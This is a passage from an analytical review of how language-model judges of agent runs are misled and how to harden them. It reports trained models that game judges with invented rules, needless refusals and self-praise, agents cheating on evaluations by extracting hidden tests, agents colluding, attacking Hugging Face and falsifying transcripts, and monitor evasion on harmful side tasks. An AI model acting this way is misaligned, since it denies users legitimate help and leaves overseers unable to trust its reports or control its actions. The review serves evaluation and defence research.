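Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, studied a simpler situation and planted nothing in their main experiment. A model answered factual or mathematical questions, and a judge decided whether each answer was correct. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning the model had written to reach it. The experiment used ten judges and 500 questions from each dataset, and the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

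The table shows results for answers by Qwen3-8B to short factual questions, of which only 23.2% were right. (The paper defines its main error measure as a share of the wrong answers, but its columns add up only if this is a share of all answers. The percentages below have been converted accordingly.)

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, answer only | Wrong answers passed, with reasoning | Right answers passed, answer only | Right answers passed, with reasoning |
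|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The three weaker judges, at the top of the table, passed many more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. One of the wrong answers named the woman in the music video for a Green Day song. Its reasoning started by placing the song on the wrong album, then continued coherently. Tu and colleagues suggest that weaker judges respond to this local coherence and miss the early mistake.

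Seeing the reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 63% to 76%, and Claude's from 76% to 84%. The researchers take this as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. But strictness alone helps a lot on these questions, where a judge that rejected every answer would have been 77% accurate. Claude rejected almost half of the right answers when it saw the reasoning. If half of the answers had been right and the judges' error rates had stayed the same, seeing the reasoning would have lowered Claude's accuracy from about 81% to 74% but raised DeepSeek's from about 73% to 76%. DeepSeek is therefore the better example of a judge that got useful information from the reasoning.

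When questions are easy, seeing the reasoning appears to help judges. On a set of school maths problems, where Qwen3-8B answered 94% correctly, most of the weak judges became more accurate with the reasoning only because they passed nearly everything. On a balanced set of 140 answers to harder maths problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge fell from 68% to 58% when it saw the reasoning, and GPT-4o's fell from 96% to 90%.

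The strong judges lost their advantage when a stronger model wrote the reasoning. On factual questions answered by DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer. If so, a judge that resists the reasoning of today's agents may still be misled by a more capable agent, even if that agent isn't trying to mislead it.

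Judges also penalised reasoning that read badly. Inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning cut GPT-4o's overall pass rate from 49% to 18%, while putting them at the end cut it only to 39%. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate fell from 24% to 1% with the statements at the start, although 45% of the answers were right. Replacing the true statements with false ones often lowered pass rates further, but not consistently. An agent that completes its task may therefore lose credit if its record is untidy, and an agent with a polished record may gain some.

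The judges in this study could check an answer only against what they already knew, so it is understandable that a detailed explanation influenced them. The judges of web agents also had the actions and screenshots, but were still influenced.

### Limits of the rewriting experiment

Khalifa and colleagues planted the false reasoning, so they didn't measure how often agents write it themselves. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that agents in two customer-service domains falsely claimed success in 45–48% of their failures, and that judges relied on such confident closing messages. But the false claims agents make on their own may be less persuasive than the ones Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for the web experiment. The agents in that experiment used different models, and nobody had asked them to win over a judge. An agent trained against a particular judge, however,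 might find wording that works better than any of the five kinds tested.

The labels are another source of doubt. Only two or four of the 50 tasks used to check GPT-5's labels were successes. The full set contains about 440 successes, of which at most 300 can come from AgentRewardBench, so at least 140 (28%) of the 500 runs that GPT-5 labelled must be successes. The checked tasks therefore can't have been a representative sample.

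AgentRewardBench's labels are also open to dispute. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert re-examined 30 of the benchmark's more plausible successes and rejected 8. In one of those 8, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a picture of a phone screen. Mistakes like this affect recall more than false positive rates because they count failures as successes.

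Wrong labels affect the central finding less than the individual rates. Each judge saw the same actions and screenshots twice, so a verdict that changed from failing to passing shows that the reasoning mattered, whatever the true outcome was. Correct labels are needed to show that the change was a mistake. If some of the supposed failures were really successes, a few of the changed verdicts corrected an earlier error.

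The experiment covers only web tasks, in which the agent can't tamper with the evidence the judge sees. Agents that write code or manage files can sometimes alter that evidence, so their false accounts may be harder to catch. Khalifa and colleagues also tested warnings to the judge and longer deliberation, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on newer ones. The nearest test is in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li asked judges whether code patches had fixed real software issues, and randomized for each patch whether the judge also saw the coding agent's final message. Li expected the message to make judges accept more failed patches, but found no such effect for any of the three judges.

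That result is encouraging for coding agents, but it doesn't contradict the web experiment. Li added only the agents' final messages, as written, and not the reasoning from every step. A patch is also a complete record of the agent's work in a form that language models read well. A judge of a web run has to piece together what happened from clicks and screenshots, so it depends more on the agent's explanation.

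Newer judges can still reinterpret evidence to fit a false statement. In one run studied by Brown and colleagues, an agent had sorted a set of files correctly, but a planted note said that an expert had judged the work a failure. The judge inspected the files and confirmed they were in the right place. It then speculated that the official check had probably looked at a different copy of the folder, and failed the run with a stated confidence of 0.82. However, because the note was framed as an expert's finding, it may have carried more authority than an agent's description of its own work would.

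## Judge-gaming that arises in training and in agent runs

Khalifa and colleagues planted the false accounts in the web experiment, but gaming can also develop on its own. If a judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training, outputs that exploit the judge's errors receive higher rewards, and training makes them more common. Agents may also look for weaknesses in their graders while working on a task, though in most documented cases the grader was a program, not a language model.

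### How training amplifies a judge's errors

Suppose a developer trains an agent with the invented judge from the first section, which passes 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones. The agent can work through each task honestly, and then it succeeds 40% of the time. Or it can stop early and write a convincing account of success, and then it succeeds only 10% of the time. The false account leads the judge to pass 60% of the failures, close to GPT-4o's 56% with invented progress. The judge therefore passes

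0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of the honest runs, and

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63% of the runs with a false account.

The false account earns more, although the agent completes a quarter as many tasks. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round of training changes the odds that the agent writes a false account according to the difference in average reward:

new odds = old odds × exp(*η* × (0.63 − 0.54)),

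where *η* sets the speed of learning. If the odds double each round and the agent starts by writing a false account in one run out of 1,000, training goes like this:

| Round | Runs with a false account | Runs the judge passes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 54% | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 54% | 39% |
| 10 | 51% | 59% | 25% |
| 15 | 97% | 63% | 11% |

A developer who watched only the judge's pass rate would see steady improvement. Checking the judge before training wouldn't help much either, because only about one run in 1,000 would contain a false account.

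The judge's average error rate matters less here than whether the agent can find outputs that raise it. If the judge passed 30% of failures regardless of how the agent described them, it would pass only 36% of the runs with a false account, and training would make such runs rarer. In this example, training would make false accounts more common only if they got more than half of the failures past the judge.

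### Small judges and a reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this process in real models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained chat models to answer ordinary user requests, with a small judge supplying the reward. They used a larger reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge to check whether the models were exploiting the small judge. If the small judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall, the model has learned to exploit errors that the two judges don't share, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

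The reference judge first scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, reasoned first. The reasoning judges began by imitating the reference judge's chains of thought as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

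reward = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81,

where *ŝ* is the small judge's score and *s* is the reference judge's. A judge that was off by 3 points received 0.89, and one that gave no valid score received −1. This last stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format.

Each finished judge then provided the reward for training three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. For each request, the chat model wrote eight answers, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 separate requests.

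Most of the chat models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the full 9 points from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge fell to a low level. A larger training judge delayed this decline but didn't prevent it. The researchers also penalised one model for drifting from its original behaviour, but the decline occurred at all four penalty strengths.

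With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Someone who saw only these scores would have thought that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of the Llama models and found that it had stopped helping users. It refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It also made its answer appear to end early, so that the praise seemed to come from someone else. This trick was aimed at a model judge, and it also worked on the reference judge.

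In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. In its chain of thought, the reference judge treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, and noted that the answer contained nothing adversarial. It gave the answer 9 out of 9. This reasoning may well have been faithful, since the supposed rule is a plausible cause of the high score and the reasoning mentioned it, unlike the rationales in the label studies. But an auditor would have to compare the reasoning with the user's request to discover that nobody had set such a rule.

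The judge's instructions already said to treat answers crafted to earn a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

### Why the trick worked on both judges

The reasoning judges didn't do better simply because they agreed more closely with the reference judge. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the last column describes how the reference judge scored the chat models late in training:

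| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's chains of thought | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's chains of thought | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, taught from medium-length chains of thought | 86.0 | Intermediate |
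| 4B, taught from long chains of thought | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, taught from long chains of thought | 89.3 | High |

(The paper gives exactly 85.99 for both of the judges listed at 86.0, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

On a fixed set of answers, the 14B judge with written criteria agreed with the reference judge more than any other judge did, but the models trained with it ended with low scores. Models trained with the 4B judge, which had learned from long chains of thought, ended with high scores even though that judge agreed less with the reference. Agreement on the fixed set therefore didn't predict how models would score after training.

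Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to produce models that the reference judge scores highly. But some of those high scores came from gaming. A small judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably also picks up its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the small judge also works on the reference judge. Judges that learned to reason without examples from the reference judge support this interpretation, because they also reasoned before scoring but the models they trained couldn't fool the reference judge.

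### Scores from a judge not used in training

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. Its prompts, its judge and its method of comparison all differed from those used in training. The researchers tested the Llama model described above and a second one, which they had trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs. The figures are the models' scores against the rival, after the benchmark's adjustment for style:

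| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

A small model from 2024 thus scored almost as high as o3, and GPT-4.1 rated the small model's answers above its own. The model trained with the pairwise judge learned instead to add invented requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met and the rival's might not, and to praise its answer repeatedly. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the additions as if the user had written them. Without the adjustment for style, this model scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

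The benchmark results don't include Llama-3.1-8B before training, so the size of the gain is unknown. But the table includes Nemotron, a much larger related model, and its low scores suggest that the gain was very large. Transfer to other judges is less certain. The two Qwen chat models didn't reach comparable scores on the benchmark, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' judges lack.

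These models also wrote single answers, which the judges had almost nothing to check against, whereas a judge of an agent's run can compare the agent's claims with its actions and observations. Training on a judge's verdicts doesn't always end badly. The phone agent that Wang and colleagues trained with their best judge still completed almost half of the easier tasks. But their agent may not have trained long enough to learn to game the judge, since Liu and colleagues saw the sharp rise only after several hundred steps.

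### Cheating and the measured ability of GPT-5.6 Sol

Agents can also cheat during an evaluation, when their scores are no longer used to train them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR (2026) couldn't reliably measure its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallowed. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In both cases it exploited programs and files rather than persuading a model judge. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

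The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts the cheating:

| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model does well on short tasks and tries ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It cheats on seven, honestly completes one and honestly fails two. Counting the cheats as failures gives 1 success in 10, so the time horizon must be well under 30 hours. Counting them as successes gives 8 in 10, which puts the horizon beyond the longest task, where the estimate is mostly extrapolation. Leaving them out gives 1 in 3, and three tasks are too few to support a firm estimate.

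METR considers none of its three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The figure from the usual method may not be a lower bound, because it counts any cheating that METR missed as a success. It can also understate what a model could do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. METR adds that the wording of tasks and of the agent's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

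Much of the misbehaviour was easy to see, which METR finds somewhat reassuring. It would be more worried by a model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Research from 2025 found that penalising a model for bad reasoning can lead it to hide the reasoning and keep misbehaving. METR therefore credits OpenAI with not training against the agent's chain of thought. Anthropic (2025) reports a similar practice for Claude Opus 4.5.

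### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation made elaborate efforts to fool a model judge, although the evaluation didn't have one. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

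The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, and within hours of making contact they had found a way to generate the flags without completing the tasks.

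The agents hesitated to submit those flags because they had inferred from the paper that introduced the benchmark that a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, and the generated flags would have passed. The actual scorer was a program, so the agents' further efforts were aimed at a model judge that didn't exist.

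At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% succeeded in falsifying parts of the record of their actions, though METR saw only small tests. The agents tried to change the record of actions and observations but seemed uninterested in changing their reasoning, which is the reverse of the rewriting experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. A judge could have read the whole plan in that reasoning. METR doesn't know why the agents left it alone. They may have learned in training that graders don't look at their reasoning, or got the idea from the benchmark's paper.

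METR inferred the motive largely from the agents' chains of thought and messages, which may not reflect their actual reasoning. The agents' behaviour supports what they wrote, since they would have had little reason to falsify a transcript for a scorer that checked only the flag. Even so, the investigators had six days to review more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The incident is also weak evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's own tendencies, because that model accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Redwood Research. Most of the rest came from an internal OpenAI model.

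### Reasoning about graders at Anthropic

Agents also think about graders in ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes cases of this from early in the model's training, in tasks that involved operating everyday software. The prompts didn't say that anyone would grade the work, although details such as a nearly empty computer hinted at a test.

In one case, the model had to add a post to a scheduling tool. Its chain of thought listed what a grader would probably check, such as whether the post contained a certain web address. In another, the user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date instead of asking the user.

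The model's reasoning didn't specify whether a program or another model would do the grading, though a program could perform the checks it listed for the post. The model's choices were often harmless. For example, when it considered a grader while setting up a web analytics query, both of its options would have worked. Anthropic is still concerned because this reasoning implies that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic found no clear cases in the final model.

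A less harmless example comes from a test of dangerous capabilities, in which a version of the model without the usual safeguards faced two requirements it couldn't fully satisfy together. It reasoned that the grader could easily check one but probably not the other, and it favoured the one that was easy to check.

A model may also represent a grader internally without mentioning it. To look for this, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the model's activations at 50 random points in each. A tool translated the activations into short descriptions, and a Claude model decided whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of the episodes, the Claude model found signs of such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the output of the model in training mentioned grading.

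The figure is very sensitive to false alarms. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 4.9% of episodes with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the signs are real, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The true rate could also be higher, since the method examined only a small part of each episode. Signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader appeared in 0.5% of episodes, including some in which the prompt mentioned grading.

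Anthropic also tested whether its models report failures in their work. It gave each model the record of a coding run that had partly failed, for example because tests didn't pass or a requested feature was missing, and a user then asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. (Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but the figures imply more than sevenfold.) A summary that left out these problems would mislead a judge that relied on it, just as it would mislead the user. The runs were short and the models hadn't produced them, so the rates may differ when models summarize long runs of their own.

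In another of the system card's tests, the target was clearly a model judge, but the agents had instructions to deceive it. Each agent had to complete a normal task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of another model, which reviewed the whole trajectory. Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1% of runs when the reviewer could read its reasoning and in 12% when the reviewer couldn't. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in about 93% of runs, even though it knew that the reviewer would see this reasoning. Mythos Preview did so in about 21%.

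## Changing what the judge sees and how it decides

To guard against false accounts, developers can change the judge's instructions and procedure or the evidence it receives. Several of these measures reduce the number of failed runs that the judge passes. That alone doesn't show that the judge has become better at telling failures from successes, because rejecting more runs of every kind would have the same effect.

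### Warnings and rubrics

The easiest measure is to warn the judge. *Gaming the Judge* added two sentences to the judge's instructions, telling it to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. On runs with invented progress, the warning cut the rise in GPT-4o's false positive rate from 27 points to 18. It cut the rise from 7.5 points to 3 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B.

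The warning removed 60% of the effect for two judges that were already fairly robust, but only about 10% for the judge that was easiest to mislead. One likely reason is that a judge can follow the instruction only if it can read the screenshots. For example, telling a judge to check the calendar doesn't help if it can't see which date is highlighted.

The researchers also tried WebJudge, a rubric method from *An Illusion of Progress?*. The judge first lists the key points that the agent must complete, then checks the run against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning, and several judges still had a rise of more than 10 points under both measures.

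WebJudge also applies strict rules, so its results don't isolate the effect of the key points. One rule fails any agent that repeats actions without making progress, which would catch the agent that went back and forth between irrelevant cruise pages. Another fails an agent that types all its requirements into a search box when it should have used the site's filters, even if the search finds the right item. Rules like these lower the false positive rate whatever the agent writes, but they also fail some good runs.

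### Votes and longer reasoning

A developer can also use more computation for each verdict. Khalifa and colleagues sampled between 4 and 32 independent verdicts on each run and took the majority. With invented progress, the share of failures that GPT-4o passed rose by nearly 93% with 4 votes and about 84% with 32. The paper doesn't say whether these rises are relative, but they must be, because GPT-4o already passed 29% of failures and could not pass another 93%. If that 29% stayed the same under voting, the absolute rise fell from about 27 points to 24.5. The warning reduced the rise by more than three times as much, with almost no extra computation.

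Majority voting cancels random errors but not errors that the votes share. If each vote has a 40% chance of passing a particular failed run, the majority of five votes passes it 32% of the time. If the agent's account is persuasive enough to raise that chance to 70%, the majority passes it 84% of the time. Voting therefore helps on runs where the false account usually fails to persuade the judge, and makes things worse where it usually succeeds. This fits the researchers' finding that voting helped more against confident wording, a weaker manipulation, where going from 4 to 32 votes cut GPT-4o's relative rise from 23% to 15%.

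Letting the judge reason for longer had a similar partial effect. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens cut its relative rise under invented progress from 36% to 22%. Under confident wording, the rise fell from 23% to 12% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but part of that reduction disappeared at larger budgets.

For comparisons of chat answers, there is better evidence on cost. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning before the verdict, and tried several ways to improve the judges that didn't reason. These are the results for the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark:

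| Addition to a judge that doesn't reason | Gain in accuracy (points) | Computation, relative to no addition |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several verdicts | 0.9 | 3.0× |
| Seven worked examples | 4.5 | 8.2× |
| A written rubric | 4.9 | 1.3× |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.2 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 10.5 | 1.8× |

The rubric did better than reasoning on safety questions (95.3% against 87.7%), where the right verdict depends on a detailed policy that the rubric can include. Overall, reference answers gave a little over half the gain that reasoning did, and an agent's task often has no single correct answer to use as a reference.

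Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent when the researchers planted a cue. When the cue was a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one answer, reasoning raised average consistency from 86.6% to 91.8%. The gain was smaller when the cue named an answer's supposed author, and on the hardest chat questions consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. These results support reasoning before the verdict as a sensible default, but none of the tests involved agents or false accounts of actions, so they don't show that reasoning protects against them.

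### Hiding the agent's reasoning

Hiding an agent's chain of thought from a judge prevents false reasoning from misleading it, but may also make the judge miss more successes. Removing the reasoning from unaltered runs lowered recall for the judges that Khalifa and colleagues tested. For o4-mini, recall fell by more than 13 points from about 80%, which implies that it recognised about 67% of successes without the reasoning. The researchers think the judges struggled to interpret the agent's actions without its explanations.

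The paper reports that hiding the reasoning or giving a strong warning lowered flip rates by up to 30–40%. This is a surprisingly small drop for hidden reasoning, because the original and rewritten versions of a run are identical without the reasoning, so any remaining flips between them would have to be noise. The researchers may instead have compared verdicts given without the reasoning to earlier verdicts given with it. In that case, some flips would reflect the missing information.

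Hiding the chain of thought also leaves the agent's final message visible to the judge. The judge has to read that message because it is often the result itself, for example when the user asked a question. *An Illusion of Progress?* traced many of one judge's false positives to false claims in final answers, and hiding the earlier reasoning would not prevent those errors.

### Strictness and discrimination

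Khalifa and colleagues found that the judges with the lowest false positive rates under manipulation also had the lowest recall. They conclude that the measures mostly make judges stricter and don't help them distinguish real progress from invented progress.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to test this. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how successful each run looks and passes the run if the impression exceeds some threshold. Successful runs look better on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations, is

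*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A judge that passes both groups equally often has a *d*′ of 0. Raising the threshold lowers recall and the false positive rate together and leaves *d*′ unchanged. If *d*′ goes up, the judge has become better at telling the groups apart.

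In an invented example, a warning lowers a judge's false positive rate from 56% to 38% and its recall from 80% to 65%. Its *d*′ is 0.84 − 0.15 = 0.69 before the warning and 0.385 + 0.305 = 0.69 after it. Someone who looked only at the false positive rate would report an 18-point improvement, even though the judge discriminates no better than before.

The published figures for GPT-4o allow a rough check of the real warning. If the warning only raised the threshold, the threshold would have to move by about 0.76 standard deviations to reduce the rise to 18 points:

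| | GPT-4o without the warning | The same judge with a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 92% | 73% |
| Failures passed, original reasoning | 29% | 10% |
| Failures passed, invented progress | 56% | 28% |
| Rise in the false positive rate | 27 points | 18 points |

Strictness alone would therefore explain the smaller rise if the warning lowered GPT-4o's recall by about 18 points. The paper reports drops of 10 to 20 points for strong warnings and hidden reasoning, so its figures are compatible with the researchers' conclusion. But if GPT-4o's recall fell by closer to 10 points, the warning did improve discrimination somewhat.

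The calculation is less clear-cut for hidden reasoning. With the original reasoning visible, o4-mini's *d*′ was about 2.4. The paper reports that hiding the reasoning did not substantially improve precision. If o4-mini's precision stayed at 94%, its false positive rate fell only from 6.4% to about 5.3%, and its *d*′ dropped to about 2.0. Hiding honest reasoning would then have made the judge worse at telling successful runs from failed ones, as well as stricter. If every failed run had instead contained invented progress, o4-mini's *d*′ with the reasoning visible would have been about 1.9, only slightly below the estimated 2.0 with it hidden. Hiding the reasoning would barely help this judge even in that case. It could help GPT-4o more, since invented progress cut that judge's *d*′ from 1.9 to 1.2.

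Judges with similar summary scores can also differ in *d*′. o4-mini and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had nearly the same F1 score, but their *d*′ values were 2.4 and 2.0. All these values assume that impressions are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. They also have a margin of error, which would be about ±0.19 for a judge like the one in the invented example, tested on 440 successes and 360 failures.

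A stricter judge can still be useful. In reinforcement learning, where a false positive rewards a failed attempt, a developer may accept a judge that fails some successful runs. But a developer who only wants strictness can get it more directly, for example by having the judge give a score and raising the pass mark.

### Collecting evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues tried to stop judges from deciding first and finding reasons afterwards. Their procedure has three stages:

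1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note must quote or point to the passage that supports it, and the judge may not yet give a verdict.
2. The notes are now locked, and the judge uses only them to give each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The judge adds up the scores, ranks the summaries and writes a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

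The researchers compared this with a prompt that asked directly for a verdict and with one that merely told the judge to consider the four criteria. The ranges cover the five small judges:

| | Direct verdict | Criteria named | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when the judge saw no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed once the judge saw the correct labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
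| Verdicts that moved towards a padded summary | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
| Verdicts that moved towards a confident summary | 4–11% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Judges were more susceptible to padding and confident wording when given named criteria than when asked for a direct verdict. The researchers suggest that a criterion such as fluency gives the judge a reason to reward an assertive tone. In a rubric for an agent's judge, a criterion such as "worked systematically" could have the same effect.

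The evidence-first procedure may be stable partly because it produces many ties. Its scores are whole numbers, so a label that influences the judge only slightly may not change any of them. But ties can't explain all of the stability, because judges with named criteria also declared many ties and still changed most of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels.

The paper also reports that evidence-first judges were the closest to an even split when they saw no labels, but its measure multiplies the imbalance by the share of verdicts that weren't ties. Gemma-2-9B scored a very low 0.005 with 93.7% ties, which works out to a split of about 54 to 46 among the pairs where it made a choice. Its direct verdicts scored 0.018 with almost no ties, which is a more even split of about 51 to 49. (The paper's own count of 540 to 460 for those verdicts doesn't match that score.)

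Most of the experiments used summaries of equal quality, where a tie is the right answer. They therefore can't show whether the procedure still finds the better summary when one exists, which is what *d*′ measures for agents. A test with planted factual errors would help. The judge could see the labels while writing its notes, so they could have influenced which evidence it collected, and locking the notes would then preserve that bias. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and didn't measure the added cost, though they expect it to be modest.

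The procedure was tested on summaries, not agents. For the Beppu booking, a judge would have to write down the check-in date and cite the step that set it before deciding anything. This would help only if the citation had to be an action or a screenshot. If the judge could cite the agent's reasoning, it could write down the false claim that the agent had selected 30 March and then base its decision on it.

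### Leaving out labels and consequences

If a date or an author's name has nothing to do with quality, the simplest protection is not to show it to the judge. This is easy when the judge is comparing two short stories, but harder with an agent's trajectory, where the same kind of information can be evidence. A filter that removed every date from the Beppu booking would also remove the mistake that decided the verdict. A developer would have to separate facts about the run's origin, such as the name of the agent's model, from facts that the task depends on.

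It is easier to leave out what will happen to the agent after a low score, since a judge doesn't need this information to decide whether the agent booked the right nights. The benefit may be small, because there is only weak evidence that mentioning such consequences makes judges more lenient, but leaving them out has little downside.

### Checking the final state

A program can often check what the agent changed without reading anything the agent wrote. It might look in a spreadsheet for the correct total or in a calendar for a new appointment. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such programs with a language-model judge on 120 completed computer-use agent runs that people had also graded. The programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, while the judge agreed with it on 95.

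The judge's procedure resembles collecting evidence before scoring. For each criterion, it read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence, then scored the criterion from the screenshots of those steps. It could also request more screenshots. It agreed with people on 92.2% of individual criteria, while the programs agreed on 97.3%. A judge can get most criteria right and still get many runs wrong, because one wrong criterion may change the overall verdict.

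The researchers attribute the difference to what each checker can see. A screenshot may show only part of a terminal window, while a program can inspect the application's state directly. Relying on the agent's reasoning may also weaken the judge, since a misleading account could draw the judge's attention away from the screenshot that shows the mistake.

These results are much better than those of the official rules in AgentRewardBench, which recognised only 55.9% of successful runs. Part of the reason may be that a program that checks the state of an application doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its answer. But someone has to write the program for each task, and not every task leaves a state that shows whether the agent succeeded. For example, a research report can be in the right folder and still be wrong. A check of the final state can also miss damage along the way, such as a duplicate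 booking that the agent didn't cancel, unless the programmer thought to look for it. Agents can also game programs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

A judge with tools can partly address this by inspecting the environment directly. *AJ-Bench* (2026) benchmarks such judges. An ordinary judge reads only the trajectory, and *AJ-Bench* instructs it to consider whether the agent followed logical steps. A well-written false account could make almost any sequence of clicks look logical, but a judge that can open the application has other evidence to consider.

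### Checking the agent's claims

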